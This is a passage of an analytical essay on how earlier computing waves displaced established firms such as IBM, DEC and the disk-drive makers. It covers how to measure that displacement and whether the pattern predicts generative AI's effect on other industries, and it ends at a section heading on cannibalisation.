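# How earlier computing waves displaced established companies, and whether the pattern predicts AI's effect on other industries

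## What counts as losing position, and how its speed is measured

Several times since the 1960s, computing has changed which companies lead an industry. Makers of smaller machines took much of the computer market from IBM, which had dominated it in the mainframe era. Networks that split data into packets and send them over shared lines undercut telephone companies that had reserved a line for every call. Newspapers lost much of their advertising to the web. In some other industries, established companies benefited from the same technology. The largest American banks, for example, hold a larger share of their market now than they did in the 1990s.

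Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, commentators have drawn a forecast from part of this record. The simplest version is that computing overturned its own industry and then telecommunications, so AI will overturn the rest. *From Networks to Business Models, AI Is Rewiring Telecom*, a TechNewsWorld opinion column by the telecoms analyst Jeff Kagan, presents AT&T's fall as a warning to every industry that AI touches. *How AI Will Disrupt Big Tech* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) argues that today's technology giants rose on inventions that brought down IBM, and that AI now threatens many of these giants in a similar way. *What Past Computing Breakthroughs Teach Us About AI*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, goes further and calls the past a "blueprint".

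Kagan's example is more complicated than the lesson he draws from it. By his own account, the regional Bell companies moved into long-distance calls while AT&T was still barred from selling local access, so regulators contributed to the result as well as engineers. David Moschella reads history the opposite way in *Industry Disruption Isn’t Accelerating; It’s Shifting to the Physical World*, written for the Washington think tank ITIF soon after ChatGPT appeared. He points out that telephone companies, record labels and retail stores are all still in business. He and Kagan can both be right, because they are counting different things.

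### The waves and the terms

Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* describes the technology analyst Benedict Evans's view that the industry reorganises around a new platform every 10 to 15 years. A platform here means a set of compatible hardware and software standards around which buyers and sellers invest. The waves overlap, and the dates below mark only when each became commercially important.

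- Mainframe: the 1960s, with IBM's System/360 family (1964).
- Minicomputer: the mid-1960s onward, with Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8 (1965), a machine cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department.
- Personal computer: 1975, with the Altair kit. IBM's own model followed on 12 August 1981.
- Internet: the mid-1990s, when web browsers brought it to the general public.
- Generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or actions on request): November 2022, with ChatGPT.

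An incumbent is a firm that leads a market or is well established in it when a new technology arrives, as IBM was when the PDP-8 went on sale.

The idea of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that became a journal article in 1995. The paper describes a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving, and whose improvement makes invention in those industries more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and over 80 percent by 1930. Besides making power cheaper, motors let owners lay out the factory floor to suit the work, whereas steam-driven factories had to group their machines around belts and shafts.

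*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) calls generative AI a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it across a wide range of occupations and tasks. That covers only the first property. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains why the others matter with the example of the light bulb, which also spread everywhere, but whose effect on productivity growth faded once the market was full.

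A supplying industry makes and sells the new technology, and a using industry buys it to make something else. Computer makers are suppliers and banks are users, though the distinction is not perfectly clear, since banks wrote most of the early transaction-processing software themselves. The forecast about AI depends on applying a pattern from supplying industries to using industries. A company selling better computers could displace IBM but not the banks that buy them. Telephone companies fell in between, because they bought computing equipment and also sold a service, carrying signals over distance, that computer networks could perform.

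Complementary assets are the things besides the technology itself that a firm needs to profit from it, such as customers, distribution, licences, data and reputation. The standard account is Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper. His leading example is EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI brought the machine to the United States in 1973, lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. His opposite example is IBM's personal computer. Its design and components were not advanced for 1981, yet IBM had shipped more than half a million by the end of 1984.

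Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends partly on how easily others can copy it. Strong patents give an inventor time to build or buy whatever else it needs. Where copying is easy, profit goes to whoever already has the factories, sales force and service network. Profit also depends on whether those assets can be hired. Almost any running-shoe factory can make a new running shoe, so the designer can hire one. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for that engine, and someone had to risk money on them before the cars had sold.

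### Four outcomes under one word

Moschella traces much of the confusion to two senses of "disruption". In everyday English it means anything that interrupts business as usual. Business schools usually use it in the sense Clayton Christensen described in 1997, when a newcomer brings down a market's leaders with a different technology or business model. Two senses are still too few, because a new technology can leave established firms in any of four conditions.

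An industry's leaders can lose their positions while the industry keeps growing. This happened to minicomputer makers when their customers moved to personal computers and local networks. It also happened in retailing, where Walmart overtook Sears and Kmart in the 1990s.

In other cases customers abandon the product altogether and the leading sellers go down with it, as the DVD shops did.

An industry's revenue can also fall steeply while the same few firms keep their market shares. The big record companies came close to this in the 2000s. Moschella is right that they survived, but a firm can survive and still lose a very large part of its income.

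Market leaders can also grow stronger. The four largest American banks had 14 percent of their market in 1997 and 20 percent by the time Bessen (2023) wrote *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*. Bessen attributes much of the change across industries to software that big firms write for their own use.

| Outcome | Industry's revenue | Old leaders' market share | Turnover among the top four |
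|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders replaced | Rises | Falls | High |
| Industry and leaders shrink together | Falls | May hold until they close | Often low |
| Revenue falls, shares hold | Falls | Steady | Low |
| Leaders grow stronger | Usually rises | Rises | Low |

Low turnover at the top therefore fits three quite different histories, one of which is ruin.

### Measures of position

Market share, a firm's portion of all sales in its market, is the most direct measure, but it depends on how the analyst defines the market. A minicomputer maker could have kept a steady third of minicomputer sales through the 1980s while its share of all computer sales fell sharply as its customers switched to personal computers.

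Rank by sales is easier to compare across industries. *Declining Industrial Disruption*, by Bessen, Denk and colleagues, measures how likely one of the four largest firms in an industry is to be outside that group four years later. It also counts the reverse, a lower-ranked firm leaping into the top four, as Michel explains in a summary of the work. Rank does not show how far apart firms are. A firm that slips from fourth to fifth by a few dollars counts as displaced, while one that falls from a commanding first to a weak fourth does not. The measure also misses the decline of a whole industry, as Bessen and his co-authors point out, using newspapers as the example.

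Revenue has the opposite fault, because it can hold steady while a company loses position. Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, grew by an average of 27 percent a year for almost a decade and reached $1.7 billion in revenue in 2013. Its 2019 revenue was about the same. Bessen's *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition* recounts that over those years Apple, Amazon and Google invested heavily in their own voice systems, and Nuance retreated to niches such as health care. Acquisitions and inflation can also make a shrinking business appear to grow.

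Profit usually reacts sooner. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) compares the technologies that listed American companies describe in their annual reports with the patents other firms have recently won, weighting each patent by its value. A firm one standard deviation more exposed to rivals' inventions had profit growth about 11 percent lower after one year and 29 percent lower after five. The data cover 1997 to 2019 and omit unpatented business ideas and inventions from unlisted companies. Start-ups are often unlisted and hold few patents, so the method is better at detecting pressure from established rivals.

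A firm's disappearance is among the worst evidence that it lost its position, although it looks like the least ambiguous. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent of the "deaths", bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Many of the firms that disappeared were bought, sometimes at a good price. A continuing name, on the other hand, can hide a takeover. SBC, one of the former regional Bells, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, so a list of telephone companies by name shows AT&T surviving without a break.

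Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can move long before the expected events happen. The value of the American stock market fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974 and stayed low for about a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors saw that existing companies were not ready for information technology more than ten years before new firms brought it in. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, challenges the usual explanation, the 1973 oil shock, by noting that oil-intensive industries did no worse than others, while the sectors that relied most on information technology fell hardest. The argument is serious, but it rests on a single episode. If it is right, dating the incumbents' decline by their share prices puts it a decade earlier than dating it by their sales.

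### When to start the clock

Measuring speed also requires a starting date, and the possible dates can be decades apart. Bell Labs invented the transistor in the 1940s to replace the vacuum tubes in communications networks. Anthony (2025) writes in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* that the first commercial market was hearing aids and that transistors took decades to reach those networks.

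The same decline can seem slow, fast or ahead of mass adoption, depending on the date it is measured from. Suppose a computer maker lost its lead in 1992. That was 45 years after the transistor (1947), 17 years after the Altair and 11 years after the IBM PC, but eight years before about half of American households owned a personal computer, a level that Jovanovic gives for 2000. The most useful starting date for measuring how quickly a firm lost its customers is when those customers could first buy a workable alternative.

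The same choice of starting date affects claims about how fast AI is spreading. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. For comparison, the Harvard Gazette (2024) gives 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the personal computer after three. These comparisons count from the first mass-market product, which for the personal computer means the IBM machine of 1981. Counting from the Altair would turn the personal computer's three years into nine and make AI look even faster by comparison. Counting AI from the early neural networks of the 1950s would make it one of the slowest technologies on record. Whatever the starting date, adoption measures only how many people use a product, and a product can spread quickly without any incumbent losing its place, particularly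 if incumbents sell it.

### From a four-year rate to a yearly one

Studies report displacement over different lengths of time, so comparing them requires converting their figures to the same period. The illustration below uses round numbers close to those Bessen reports for American industry around 2000 and more recently.

Suppose 20 percent of leading firms drop out of the top group within four years. Then 80 percent remain, and if the yearly rate *r* is constant,

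(1 − *r*)⁴ = 0.8, so *r* = 1 − 0.8^(1/4) ≈ 5.4 percent.

If 20 percent of the original leaders drop out in four years, the yearly rate is about 5.4 percent. This is slightly higher than the 5 percent you get by dividing 20 by four, because each year's losses come out of a smaller surviving group. At that rate, half the original leaders are gone after 4 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 12 years. If only 10 percent drop out in four years, the yearly rate is about 2.6 percent and half are gone after about 26 years.

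These calculations assume that leaders lose position at a constant rate. Daepp and colleagues give this some support, since the listed companies in their data disappeared at roughly the same rate whatever their age. But the rate is probably less constant for losing leadership than for disappearing. A weak fourth-placed firm drops out more easily than a dominant first-placed one, so the leaders that remain after a few years are the stronger ones, and the true halfway point is likely to come later than the formula gives.

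The choice of firms can also distort the rate. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that had both appeared and vanished within their study period, half were gone in about seven years. Including companies still alive at the end cut the estimated yearly rate of disappearance from about 0.099 to 0.058, which implies a half-life of about twelve years. A history of computing based on the best-known displaced companies overstates the speed of displacement in the same way.

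Jovanovic's figures show that the rate of decline can change. The share of stock market value held by companies listed before 1935 fell by 2.2 percent a year until the early 1970s, and by 3.4 percent a year after 1974. At the earlier rate, their share would have halved in about 31 years, and at the later rate in about 20. He attributes the change to the older firms' difficulty in absorbing the personal computer and information technology. A half-life calculated from the earlier rate would have been about 11 years too long for the period in which the new technology arrived.

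## Computers: IBM, the minicomputer makers and the personal computer

IBM outlasted most of the firms that challenged it with smaller machines. Minicomputers reached laboratories in 1965, but IBM did not report an annual loss until 1991, and by then the leading minicomputer makers were in worse trouble. The personal computer contributed to the decline of both IBM and the minicomputer makers, although IBM's own PC set the standard for personal computers for several years.

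### How the System/360 kept its customers

Before 1964 IBM sold several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. A company that outgrew its machine had to rewrite its software for the next one, so switching to a rival's computer was hardly more trouble than moving to another of IBM's. The System/360 made it easier to stay with IBM. Its small and large models ran the same programs and worked with the same disk drives, so a customer could move to a bigger computer without replacing its software or drives.

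IBM spent about $5 billion on the System/360. The managers of its existing computer lines all opposed the project, but top management overruled them, according to Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson's history of how IBM and Microsoft each responded to a new technology, *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012). The 360 and its successors earned more than any other computer line for over two decades.

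IBM's lead grew more secure as customers such as banks and airlines wrote more programs for the 360 each year and trained more people to run them. Even if a rival's computer cost 30 percent less, switching saved money only if the discount exceeded the cost of rewriting those programs and retraining the staff. Bell (1984), an engineer who had led the design of DEC's computers, noted that Burroughs, Univac, NCR, Control Data and Honeywell were still losing market share, partly because mainframe customers had come to treat compatibility with IBM as the standard.

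The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some markets stay concentrated however large they become. Suppose that each firm must spend a fixed sum *F* to enter and that buyers spend *S* in total. In a standard model of competition, each of *N* firms earns *S*/*N*² before paying for its entry, so the market has room for

*N* = √(*S*/*F*) firms.

A market four times as large supports twice as many firms. In computers, however, a firm could keep raising *F*. Research, better software and a bigger service staff all attracted customers, and their cost did not depend on how many machines the firm sold. As the market grew, the leaders could afford to spend more, and anyone who wanted to compete had to match them. If the fixed cost rises with quality raised to the power *β*, the number of firms in a large market settles where

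*N* + 1/*N* = 2 + *β*/2.

Market size no longer appears in the equation. If doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by eight, *β* is 3 and *N* is about 3.2, so the market has room for three firms whether customers spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

The argument depends on buyers roughly agreeing on what quality is. IBM's corporate customers wanted reliability, compatibility and a salesman who knew their business. Engineers and scientists mostly wanted cheap computing, so IBM's spending protected it much less with them.

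### Challengers that started with other customers

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), Bresnahan and Greenstein study platforms rather than firms, because software and training tied customers to a platform. Few challengers got far by attacking an established platform directly. The successful ones used indirect entry, growing in a new market away from the incumbent and later moving into the incumbent's market.

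DEC is the standard example of a minicomputer maker. An engineer who needed a computer to control an experiment could write the programs herself and had no existing payroll system to keep running, so DEC could sell her a PDP-8 without matching the field support that kept banks loyal to IBM. Other manufacturers bought minicomputers to build into products such as machine tools and circuit testers, which took DEC into markets that its own sales staff could not have covered.

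Sales to technical users paid for better machines, which suited more kinds of work. Bell observes that minicomputers designed to respond instantly to laboratory instruments also handled business transactions well. By the late 1970s DEC's VAX was powerful enough to handle a department's commercial work, and DEC began to approach the companies that bought mainframes.

Bresnahan and colleagues recount that many IBM managers correctly predicted that DEC would move from selling to engineers to selling to IBM's corporate customers. IBM responded with the 4300, but too many divisions had a say in its design. The mainframe division insisted on keeping some mainframe technology, while the designers gave up full compatibility to make room for newer features. The 4300 cost less than a mainframe but more than DEC's VAX, and many customers preferred a machine designed for one purpose.

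Indirect entry was harder than it looks in hindsight. Bell counted about 100 attempts to build a minicomputer business between 1968 and 1972. By 1984 only seven had succeeded fully, and another 16 survived in a reduced form or a niche. At least 50 of the attempts were new companies, and only two of those, Data General and Prime, had succeeded and stayed independent. Nearly all the entrants had produced a working computer. Those that failed did so at engineering the next one, manufacturing or selling.

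Established companies from other fields did no better. Of 23 attempts inside larger organisations, Bell credits only Hewlett-Packard's with real success. So the minicomputer threatened IBM, but it was an even greater risk for the average company that tried to build one. Judging the period by DEC alone would overstate a challenger's chances.

In minicomputers, DEC soon behaved much as IBM did in mainframes. Engineers who had left DEC founded Data General in 1968 and undercut DEC's prices with a simple modern design. DEC replied in 1970 with the PDP-11 and quickly won back the market. Prime introduced a minicomputer with a much larger memory space in 1973, and DEC took about five years to match it. DEC recovered again because its factories and sales force were far bigger than Prime's. These were the complementary assets Teece describes, and they protected DEC as long as the challenger was selling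 another minicomputer.

### The crash of the early 1990s

The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, removed that advantage. Around 1970, a minicomputer maker had to design its own processor, disk controllers, operating system and programming languages. By the early 1980s, a new firm could buy nearly all of these. Bell joked that such a firm needed only a part-time president, someone with a spreadsheet, someone to assemble circuit boards, a programmer to load the operating system and a helper or two. The processor in the firm's machine could match a traditional minicomputer's at a small fraction of the cost.

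*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) describes how the structure of the whole industry changed. In 1980 the dominant computer makers were vertically integrated, meaning each produced most of its own chips, hardware and software. By 2000 such firms had almost vanished. Baldwin's explanation starts with modularity. When standard connections join the parts of a computer, many firms can try to improve each part at the same time and buyers can combine the best results, while a company that makes every part itself is limited to the attempts it can pay for.

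Around 1990 it became practical for large customers to move work off their central computers and onto desktop machines linked to shared servers. Platforms that had developed in separate markets began competing for the same corporate budgets, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call a "competitive crash". Customers could also assemble a system from several suppliers. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the pressure on mainframes came mainly from makers of minicomputers and workstations (powerful single-user machines for engineers) and much less from PC makers. They add that IBM's mainframe managers had denied throughout the 1980s that this could happen.

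| Firm | Peak revenue | First annual loss | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $69 billion in 1990, before the crisis | 1991 | Still independent |
| DEC | About $14.6 billion in fiscal 1996 | Fiscal 1991 | Compaq bought it in 1998 |
| Wang | About $3 billion in fiscal 1989 | Fiscal 1987 | Filed for bankruptcy in August 1992 |
| Data General | About $1.5 billion in fiscal 1997 | Fiscal 1987 | EMC bought it in 1999 |

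IBM lost $2.8 billion in 1991, $5.0 billion in 1992 and $8.1 billion in 1993. Its workforce shrank from about 374,000 at the end of 1990 to about 256,000 three years later, a fall of nearly a third.

The minicomputer makers fell faster than IBM. Wang's main business was office word processing, and a personal computer with a word-processing program did the same job and many others. Wang filed for bankruptcy 11 years after the IBM PC went on sale. DEC lost $2.8 billion in fiscal 1992 on sales of about $14 billion, or 20 cents per dollar of sales, while IBM lost 13 cents per dollar in its worst year. In 1998 Compaq, which had started 16 years earlier by copying IBM's personal computer, bought DEC for $9.6 billion.

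Revenue would have been a poor warning of decline at DEC and Data General, because both had their highest sales several years after their first annual loss. By then DEC was selling personal computers and services alongside its older lines, so each dollar of revenue brought it less profit and less control over the customer.

IBM most likely survived longer because leaving it was expensive for customers. A bank giving up its mainframe had to replace the programs that recorded every account. Many minicomputer users had less to rewrite, and they increasingly chose Unix, an operating system that ran on many makers' machines. In 1984, Bell saw the danger to minicomputer makers and named their installed base, private standards and large departments as obstacles to change. In the same article, he predicted that IBM would keep winning in every kind of computing because of its size and ambition. IBM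 had the largest share of the personal computer market that year.

### How IBM won the personal computer market and lost it

Personal computers also sold first outside IBM's customer base, to hobbyists and people who played games. At the end of the 1970s, office workers began buying Apple machines to run VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet. A small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, had been studying these computers and proposed that IBM build one.

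Bresnahan and colleagues report that IBM kept the project outside its normal procedures. The group reported directly to the chief executive and had less than a year to deliver, while IBM's normal engineering process might have taken two or three years to reach a decision. Any executive who objected had to travel to headquarters at once to defend the objection, and none did so in the following year.

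The group bought its processor from Intel and most other parts from other suppliers. It published technical details so that other companies could write software and make accessories, and it sold through Sears and the ComputerLand chain as well as IBM's own sales force. The group first sought an operating system from the maker of CP/M, the leading product, but the company's owner feared that IBM would exploit what it learned. It then turned to Microsoft, a firm with 32 employees, which bought an imitation of CP/M to supply to IBM.

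IBM's official forecast for the PC was a little over 200,000 machines, but the early models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent.

The PC's success brought its division into conflict with the rest of IBM. The PCjr, a cheaper home model launched in 1983, had a keyboard that reviewers ridiculed, and IBM had to write off unsold stock. A start-up could have absorbed the embarrassment, but IBM's mainframe division sold reliability above all and objected to having the company's name attached to a well-publicised failure. It made the same complaint about a later model, whose only supplier of disk drives delivered faulty ones. IBM's salesmen also had to compete for customers with Sears, which sold the same machine, and they earned no commission on Sears's sales.

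IBM began to reduce the division's independence in 1983 and ended it in January 1985, when another part of the company took over sales through dealers. New products then went through company-wide consultation, and they were late and expensive. Compaq sold a computer with Intel's 80386 processor before IBM did. In the late 1980s IBM tried to regain control with the PS/2, a redesigned line with proprietary internal connections, and stopped selling its best-selling older model in the United States to push customers to the new line.

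The new design would have helped a PC exchange data with a mainframe, but few PC buyers wanted that yet, and existing expansion cards did not fit it. In 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and several other makers agreed on a rival design that accepted the old cards. From the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows defined the standard.

### Diseconomies of scope

A company has economies of scope when running two businesses together costs less than running them apart. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM suffered the reverse because its mainframe and PC businesses had to share one reputation, though each needed a different one. IBM could give the PC division its own factory and managers, but customers still saw one IBM. Mainframe buyers wanted caution and close attention, while the PC market rewarded speed and openness to outsiders. A firm that takes risks quickly will sometimes sell flawed products,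 such as a bad keyboard.

Head office could not settle this conflict with better bonuses, because no contract makes two managers care only about the company's total profit when each can affect the other's results in ways nobody can measure. Someone has to decide how to use the company's name, and if the old business decides, the new one stops behaving like its competitors. The only complete solution is to sell or spin off one of the businesses.

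This problem differs from cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's existing sales to its own new product. The quarrels inside IBM started in the early 1980s, even though a PC could not replace a mainframe at the time.

Microsoft is their second case. In April 1994 its managers discussed building a web browser but decided to leave browsers to others, because the company was preparing its own paid online service, MSN. Within a year Netscape's browser was spreading quickly. This threatened Windows, because software that ran inside a browser could run on any make of computer. In May 1995 Bill Gates reversed course in a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave".

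Microsoft then did much as IBM had done, creating a separate division for the internet. The division grew to about 4,500 people, and by late 1997 Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, had nearly caught up with Netscape's in quality. Microsoft also used its control of Windows against Netscape, requiring computer makers by contract to include Internet Explorer and pressing them to leave Netscape out.

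To win the browser market, Microsoft had to take steps that hurt its older businesses. The browser team wanted its product on every computer, including those with old versions of Windows, but the Windows team wanted to keep the browser as a reason to upgrade. America Online, the largest internet access provider, agreed to distribute Internet Explorer only in return for a place on the Windows desktop, and Microsoft had promised its MSN staff that it would keep such rivals off. Many of the MSN staff resigned over the following year.

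After beating Netscape, Microsoft put the browser under the Windows division. It kept two extremely profitable products but had little part in the rise of search, online retailing or social networks. When Bresnahan and colleagues wrote in 2012, this looked like a lasting loss. Microsoft has since become one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, mostly to the corporate customers it already had. That recovery fits their theory fairly well, since they expect incumbents to succeed in new markets that make similar demands on their existing assets. It also shows that a firm can miss most of one wave and still be among the leaders of the next.

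### Management, antitrust and luck

By 1984, IBM's managers had noticed the PC while its market was small, broken their own rules to enter it and set the industry's standard. That makes the usual alternative explanation, that they were slow and complacent, hard to believe. But some of their later decisions look like plain mistakes. IBM may have had to compromise because its businesses shared a reputation, but it did not have to withdraw its most popular computer. Bresnahan and colleagues concede that no record shows whether the 1985 reorganisation was carefully calculated or resulted from a political fight.

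The theory explains the clones less well. Compaq was selling a compatible machine by early 1983, two years before the PC division lost its remaining independence. IBM had bought the PC's main components from firms that were free to supply other companies, and Microsoft had kept the right to license the operating system to anyone. The PC therefore fit Teece's case of an invention that is easy to copy. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that IBM could not have entered the market in time without outside suppliers, which is probably true. That suggests even a fully independent PC division would have faced many rivals and thin margins. Internal conflict explains why IBM responded so badly to these rivals, and perhaps why Compaq rather than IBM led the move to new processors.

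Antitrust pressure is a more plausible explanation for IBM's conduct in minicomputers than in PCs. The US Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case in January 1982. Bell suggests that the suit may explain why IBM did not compete aggressively in minicomputers. The dates make this possible, but he also says that IBM was busy introducing the 360, and DEC had already been selling the PDP-8 for more than three years when the government sued. The case may have had a larger effect on software. In 1969 IBM began charging separately for programs that it had included with its machines, which gave independent software firms room to grow. IBM took away the PC division's independence and designed the PS/2 after the case had ended, so the suit cannot have been the direct reason for either decision.

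Chance also affected the outcome. If the owner of CP/M had signed with IBM, Microsoft might have remained a supplier of programming tools. Bresnahan and colleagues point to the timing of IBM's internal dispute. Mainframes were selling very well in the mid-1980s, which strengthened the mainframe division just as it was arguing with the PC group. They think the mainframe division would have been in a far weaker position if the dispute had come in 1978.

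Their evidence comes from two companies, chosen because the internal records are unusually good. Many of Microsoft's documents came out in the government's later antitrust suit against it. A fair test would also need firms that shared a reputation between two conflicting businesses and prospered. Without such cases, the theory convincingly explains why IBM changed direction in 1985 but is a less certain guide to how often incumbents fail for this reason.

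### IBM since 1993

Louis Gerstner became IBM's chief executive in 1993 and dropped a plan to break the company into separate businesses. He built up a services arm that helped customers combine equipment from different makers, including IBM's competitors. Large companies found the new industry confusing and already trusted IBM, so they hired it for this work. IBM kept its mainframe business, whose machines still process transactions for banks and airlines, and sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

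Software is now IBM's largest business. IBM's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.1 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Software brought in $7.8 billion, consulting $5.3 billion and infrastructure, which includes mainframes, $3.7 billion. Mainframe revenue fell 20 percent from a year earlier. 鲍 attributes the drop to the product cycle, in which sales jump when a new model appears and then decline. Growth in other hardware more than offset the drop, and IBM (2026) named software and infrastructure as the sources of its faster growth.

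Wheatley (2026), in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back from Q2 mainframe slump*, attributes IBM's poor previous quarter mainly to mainframes. On 14 July, after IBM published weak preliminary results, its shares fell 25 percent, their largest one-day drop in more than a century. 鲍 reports that the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, admitted IBM had poorly handled customers' shift in spending from software to data-centre equipment.

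IBM's sales in the second and third quarters of 2026 amount to about $69 billion a year, the same as in 1990. US consumer prices have risen to roughly two and a half times their 1990 level, so after inflation IBM's revenue is about 40 percent of what it was before the crash.

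## Disk drives and the theory of disruptive innovation

IBM also invented the disk drive, which stores data as magnetic marks on spinning disks. Its San Jose laboratory completed the first one in 1956. It was the size of a large refrigerator and held 5 megabytes. By 1976 seventeen firms made disk drives, most of them large, diversified companies such as Control Data, Ampex and Memorex. By 1995 all of them except IBM had failed or sold out to another company.

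The business scholar Clayton Christensen chose to study disk drives on the advice of a friend, who called disk drive companies the closest thing in business to fruit flies. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (Christensen, 1993) traced which firms had led each change in the technology. He then turned this history into a general theory of why well-run companies fail in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

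Losing sixteen of seventeen firms in 19 years works out to about 14 percent a year, a rate at which half the firms would be gone in under five years. That is more than twice the yearly rate that Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed North American companies. Newcomers did little better, with 109 of the 129 firms that entered the industry after 1976 also failing by 1995.

### Three changes of size

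In the mid-1970s nearly all drives used 14-inch disks, and nearly all went to mainframe makers. Between 1978 and 1980 several new firms, among them Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum, introduced 8-inch drives holding 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes, so they had no use for these drives. DEC, Wang, Data General and other minicomputer makers paid more per megabyte for the smaller drives because a 14-inch drive was too big and expensive for a machine that stood beside a desk.

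Seagate, a start-up, introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980. It held 5 or 10 megabytes, but minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60, so Seagate and its early competitors sold mostly to makers of desktop personal computers instead. Rodime, a Scottish firm, developed the 3.5-inch drive in 1984. The 3.5-inch drive did not sell in quantity until 1987, when Conner Peripherals began shipping a light, rugged version that suited portable computers.

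| New size | Introduced | First main customers | Established makers that followed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch | 1978–80 | Minicomputer makers | One-third | About two years |
| 5.25-inch | 1980 | Desktop computer makers | Half by 1985 | About two years |
| 3.5-inch | 1984 | Portable computer makers | 35 percent by 1988 | Four years at Seagate |

Established makers led none of these changes. Two years after the 8-inch drive appeared, four of the six firms making it were new to the industry. Newcomers made up 80 percent of 5.25-inch producers two years after that drive appeared.

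Manufacturers that stayed with 8-inch drives lost their business within a few years. Of the four leading 8-inch makers, only Micropolis became a significant producer of 5.25-inch drives. Xerox, which owned Shugart Associates, closed it in 1985. Quantum's revenue was disappearing by 1986, and it survived by absorbing a partly owned subsidiary that had developed a 3.5-inch product. The subsidiary's executives took over the parent, and Christensen treats the result as a new company.

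He also writes that every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry. That can be true only of firms whose main business was selling drives to other companies, since IBM made 14-inch drives and was still in the industry in 1995. His 1993 comparison of old and new firms leaves out companies that built drives for their own computers. His reason is that IBM launched a new size when its computer divisions needed one.

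Established drive makers led the industry's hardest engineering advances. Christensen had first thought they lost ground to newcomers because they could not keep up with the engineering, but he dropped that explanation after assembling the specifications of every drive model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads, a new kind of component for reading and writing data. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four tried to use thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. The smaller drives were easier to develop because they mostly combined standard parts in a new layout. When established makers finally produced 8-inch models, these performed almost exactly as well as the newcomers' drives.

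### Listening to the wrong customers

Christensen argued that the leading drive makers failed by doing what good managers should do. They asked their best customers what they wanted, and those customers did not want smaller drives.

Christensen had good evidence for this from Seagate. In early 1985, two years before Conner Peripherals shipped its first drive, Seagate's engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers, chiefly IBM and resellers of full-sized desktop computers. These buyers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, and the prototype offered 20 at a higher cost per megabyte. The programme manager cut his sales forecast, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project because the same engineering effort would bring in more revenue on 5.25-inch drives.

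Seagate's managers had judged their own market correctly. Conner, meanwhile, sold $113 million of drives in its first year, nearly all to Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the company. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, the industry had sold almost $750 million of them. Even then, Seagate sold the new drives mainly to its old customers, often with a frame to fit them into spaces designed for larger drives.

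A disruptive innovation, in Christensen's sense, is a product that is at first worse for mainstream customers but improves quickly and then takes over their market. He contrasts it with a sustaining innovation, which gives existing customers more of what they already want, however radical its technology. One of his examples of a disruptive product is the 5.25-inch disk drive. By his figures, a typical one in 1981 held a sixth as much as an 8-inch drive, took five times as long to find data and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000.

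The inferior product wins only if it improves faster than the established customers' needs grow. Suppose those customers need a capacity *D* that grows at a rate *g* each year, while the new drive offers a smaller capacity *S* that grows at a faster rate *h*. The drive becomes good enough for them after

*t* = ln(*D*/*S*) / ln[(1 + *h*)/(1 + *g*)] years.

In 1980 minicomputer makers wanted drives that held at least 40 megabytes, and the larger of Seagate's 5.25-inch drives held 10. Christensen found that the disk capacity of a typical minicomputer grew by about 25 percent a year, while the capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent. At those rates, the drives would catch up in about seven and a half years. If they had improved by 30 percent a year, they would have taken about 35 years, and at 25 percent they would never have caught up.

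Size alone did not make a drive disruptive. Prairietek, a new firm, announced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and had almost the whole market to itself. Conner followed in early 1990 and had 95 percent of sales by the end of that year, and Prairietek went bankrupt in 1991. Conner's customers were laptop makers who were moving to notebooks and wanted a smaller drive, so Conner succeeded by listening to them. This case is some of the best evidence for the theory because the industry and the kind of change were the same as in earlier cases, and only the customers' wishes differed.

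### How much of the delay was cannibalisation

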